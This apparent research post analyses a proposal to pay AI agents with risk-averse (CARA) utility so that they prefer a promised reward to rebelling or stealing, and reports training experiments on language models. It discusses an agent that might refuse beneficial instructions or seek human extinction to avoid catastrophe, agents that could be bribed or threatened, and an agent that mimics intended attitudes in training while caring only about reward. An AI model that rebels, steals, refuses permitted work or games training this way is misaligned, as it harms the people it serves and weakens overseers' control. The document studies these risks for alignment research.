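If the designer assumes a discount rate of 10 percent and promises $634, an agent that discounts at 20 percent values the promise at $255 and prefers to rebel. An agent that discounts at 100 percent values it at $20 and would rather steal $10 today, just as an excessively risk-averse agent would. Discounting barely affects the appeal of rebellion, because an arbitrarily large prize is still arbitrarily large after discounting. CARA makes the size of the prize almost irrelevant but doesn't make the agent patient.

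A larger offer guards against underestimating the agent's discount rate. If the designer works out the payment needed at a discount rate of 10 percent a year and offers ten times that amount, the offer is enough for any rate up to about 74 percent. Paying sooner is safer still, but may not be possible. Forethought recommends late payment for work that is hard to evaluate, such as AI alignment research, because developers may need years to find out whether it was any good, so the discount rate matters most for some of the most valuable work.

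The designer could estimate the agent's discount rate by offering it guaranteed payments at different dates. If the agent applies CARA to its total discounted wealth, indifference between $100 now and $110 in a year means a rate of 10 percent, whatever the value of α. But if it applies CARA to each payment separately, the same indifference implies a rate of only 5.5 percent. The designer would have to establish which kind of agent it is.

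Another possibility is to train the agent to have a known rate. Under a method that Forethought calls payment-augmented reinforcement learning, the trainer pays the agent after every reward. Let A be the discounted value of what the agent owns and has earned so far, and let η be the discount factor that the trainer wants it to apply to money. The trainer chooses each payment so that

u(A after payment) − u(A before payment) = β × γᵗ × rₜ,

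where β sets the scale of the payments. When the agent adds up these changes, its utility equals the ordinary return multiplied by β, plus a constant. The policy with the highest expected return therefore also has the highest expected utility of wealth. With α = 0.01, β = 1, no discounting and no initial wealth, two rewards of 0.3 earn $36 and then $56, because the second payment adds to existing wealth. If η is 0.9, the second payment has to be $62.

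The exact match is also a weakness, because an agent that cares only about the reward, not the money, behaves the same in training as one with the intended attitudes. Good performance therefore wouldn't show that the agent had learned CARA or the intended discount rate. The trainer would have to test both attitudes separately, in choices where pay and reward favour different options.

### Objections to the proposal

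CARA may combine badly with the agent's other goals, because its utility is bounded above but not below. With α = 0.01, a loss of 2,000 units has a utility of about −485 million, so even a 1 in 100 million chance of that loss outweighs a near-certain gain of any size. Forethought considers an agent that cares only about human welfare and has CARA preferences over it. The agent might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people, because following it would slightly raise the risk of a terrible future. It might even try to make humanity extinct to rule out something worse.

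Forethought replies that the agent could use its pay to soften a catastrophe. A CARA agent values this almost as much as preventing one, since an extra 394 units remove 98 percent of the disutility. If the agent is more than 90 percent sure that it could still receive and spend its pay in a catastrophe, it will follow instructions that raise the risk up to about tenfold. But an instruction can raise a tiny risk a thousandfold, and the reply then holds only if the agent is nearly certain that it could receive and spend its pay. Forethought therefore advises against combining CARA with unrestricted welfare maximisation, and prefers agents that follow instructions within fixed constraints. This seems right, but it means that a designer can't safely add CARA to just any goal.

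Some tasks also require an agent to take large risks. For example, a medical research programme may have to back a project that will probably fail. Forethought replies that the agent is cautious only about its own resources, and that an employer can design the agent's pay to give it a different attitude to risk with the employer's resources, as hedge funds do with traders.

For example, suppose an agent with α = 0.01 manages a project that could earn up to $1 million. The employer pays it $230 for a profit of $1 million, $60 for half a million and nothing for no profit. These payments have utilities of about 0.90, 0.45 and 0, so the agent is indifferent between a certain half million and an even chance of a million or nothing. It behaves as if it were neutral towards the employer's risk. This works only if the employer can measure the profit and knows α. If α is really 0.02, the utilities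 are 0.99, 0.70 and 0, and the agent prefers the certain half million. Because the agent's utility has a ceiling, no payment scheme can make it neutral over unlimited profits.

Outsiders might try to buy the agent's help. Forethought replies that a CARA agent cares more about whether an offer is credible than about how large it is. If the agent thinks it has a 51 percent chance of receiving the developer's $394 and at most a 50 percent chance of receiving an outsider's payment, the outsider can't outbid the developer even by offering the whole universe.

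That reply doesn't apply to threats, because losses have no corresponding limit. With α = 0.01, the agent would pay up to $540 to remove a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000, although the expected loss is only $10. A designer could lower α to 0.0001, which would cut this payment to $10.51 but raise the necessary offer from $394 to about $39,300. The designer could instead ensure that the agent never holds much money. An agent with $100 to lose would pay $1.70 to remove a 1 percent chance of losing it. Neither remedy helps if someone threatens something the agent values more than money.

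### Evidence from training

In 2026, Kristina Zhang and colleagues tested whether training can instil CARA in language models. They asked the models to imagine having their own bank account and to choose between gambles. They trained the models on low-stakes gambles and found that the resulting caution partly carried over to astronomically high stakes.

Dhoot and colleagues tried a different method, character training. They wrote a constitution, a short list of statements about what the model is like, such as that it is "risk-averse, not timid". One copy of the model, the teacher, had the constitution in its instructions. A student copy without the constitution answered open-ended questions, and training moved its word probabilities towards the teacher's. The 960 questions covered subjects such as job offers and research budgets, and included no menus of gambles like those in the benchmark.

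They trained four open models on twelve versions of the constitution, with α = 0.01. As baselines, they trained the same models directly on Zhang and colleagues' low-stakes questions. One baseline used 1,000 worked answers, another used the same set with 300 answers replaced by exact ties, and a third used 600 pairs of good and bad answers. The table gives the share of CARA-optimal choices, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes.

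| Model | Untrained | With the constitution in its instructions | Best character-trained version | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 84.6% | 53.7% | 69.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 87.3% | 85.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 85.8% | 39.3% | 43.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 87.8% | 90.5% | 88.6% |

Character training worked well on the Gemma models and much less well on the Qwen models. The comparison somewhat favours character training, since the table shows the best of its twelve versions but the best of only three baselines. Describing the model's character worked better than giving it procedures to follow, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

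The pattern reversed when Dhoot and colleagues changed the format, for example by hiding the choice inside a longer task or asking the model to act through a software tool. They used the best character-trained version of each model from the original benchmark. "Favourable gambles accepted" refers to a separate test in which a CARA agent with α = 0.01 should gamble but one with α = 0.1 should not.

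| Model | Character-trained, four new formats | Best baseline, four new formats | Favourable gambles accepted after character training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.5% | 56.5% | 96.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 77.2% | 85.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95.0% | 49.6% | 98.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 75.0% | 82.9% | 0% |

The instructions may explain part of the reversal. On the original benchmark, every model had to think briefly and return only the label of its choice, but the new formats dropped that instruction. When the Qwen students had to divide a budget, they typically wrote thousands of words or symbols of working and usually came closest to the CARA answer. They may have learned to calculate rather than to choose cautiously without calculating.

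The larger Gemma model seems to have learned the opposite. It had the highest score on the benchmark, but it rejected every favourable gamble in the separate test and put none of its budget into gambles. Its typical answer to the budget questions was two tokens long. The three sets of questions behind its high score offer only a CARA-optimal choice and a riskier one, so a model that is far too cautious can do very well on them. Excessive caution is also a safety problem, because it can make theft attractive.

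The benchmark includes questions intended to detect such thefts, but it can't always distinguish too much caution from too little. In one example, both a risk-neutral agent and an agent with α = 0.1 would choose the option that counts as stealing.

The training carried over unevenly to other resources. On questions about computing time, the best Gemma students made the CARA choice 75 and 81 percent of the time, up from 19 and 23 percent before training. On questions about saving lives, the larger model's choices didn't change.

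Questions about a user's money bear most directly on whether an agent can combine its own caution with its user's attitude to risk. Under the constitution, the model should follow the user's preferences when it handles the user's resources. The larger Gemma model kept the two attitudes fairly separate, since its share of CARA choices rose only from 21 to 26 percent. The smaller model's share rose from 23 to 57 percent, which suggests that it applied its own caution to the user's money. Dhoot and colleagues count more CARA choices on these questions as a success, but a designer who wants the agent to match its users might count them as a failure.

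These results show that training can change how models answer questions about gambles, but nobody received any money, and no model had a real opportunity to rebel. Thornley is also an author of both training studies, so replication by a separate group would be useful.

### Did training for caution make the models impatient?

Dhoot and colleagues also measured attitudes they hadn't meant to change. A 1,000-question test measured the preference for myopic reward, meaning a smaller reward soon over a larger one later. This preference rose on average in all four models. The controls were trained the same way, but on a constitution describing a risk-neutral agent, a risk-seeking agent or a friendly mineral collector with traits unrelated to risk.

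| Model | Untrained | Risk-averse (mean of 12) | Mineral collector | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 68% | 63% | 57% | 57% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25% | 43% | 28% | 6% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% | 72% | 53% | 28% | 25% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7% | 26% | 6% | 4% | 3% |

The rise appeared in 47 of the 48 risk-averse students, so it is unlikely to be noise in the answers. The best evidence that caution itself plays a part is the comparison with the risk-neutral and risk-seeking constitutions, which have otherwise similar wording but reduced the preference in three of the four models.

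But the mineral collector accounts for about half of the rise in each Qwen model, so some of the rise seems to come from this kind of training rather than from risk aversion. The 48 students aren't independent tests, since they share four starting models and one training method. Each constitution, including each control, had only one training run per model.

More caution didn't reliably bring more impatience, either. The Gemma-4-12B student with the best benchmark score rose only from 25 to 28 percent on the myopia test, and the baselines show no consistent rise. On Qwen3.5-9B, training on worked answers produced more CARA choices than any constitution did, while the preference for myopic reward fell from 55 to 50 percent. The increase in impatience may therefore depend on describing a cautious character who is "content with enough", rather than on teaching the utility function.

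Even a reliable rise wouldn't prove that the models' time preferences had changed, because a delayed reward may never arrive and a risk-averse agent cares more about that risk. Given a choice between $500 now and a 95 percent chance of $600 next month, a patient, risk-neutral agent waits, but an equally patient CARA agent with α = 0.01 takes the $500.

The curvature of the utility function could have the same effect even when the payments are certain. Under the constitution, the model should apply the CARA curve to each change in its resources, and the curve is nearly flat above a few hundred dollars. If the model applies it to each payment separately, $500 has a utility of 0.993 and $1,000 has a utility of almost 1. A discount of 1 percent is then enough to make the model prefer $500 now to $1,000 next month. A risk-neutral model with the same discount would wait for the $1,000.

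A better experiment would vary caution and patience independently. Researchers could write constitutions that describe the agent as either risk-averse or risk-neutral, and that call it patient, call it impatient, or don't mention time. They would need several training runs for each combination, plus several unrelated characters, to measure how much the training method itself changes the answers.

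The test should use guaranteed payments small enough for the CARA curve to be almost straight. For a choice between $1 now and $1.10 next month, a curve with α = 0.01 changes the estimated discount rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the risk-averse models still choose the immediate dollar more often than the risk-neutral ones, their time preferences have probably shifted. If the difference appears only with large or uncertain payments, risk aversion is enough to explain it. Also offering the same amounts in 12 and 13 months would distinguish present bias from a higher constant discount rate.

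Researchers could use the same models to test the effect in the other direction. If training on constitutions that describe an impatient agent also changes a model's choices between immediate gambles, a designer who adjusts the attitude to either delay or risk will have to measure the other again.
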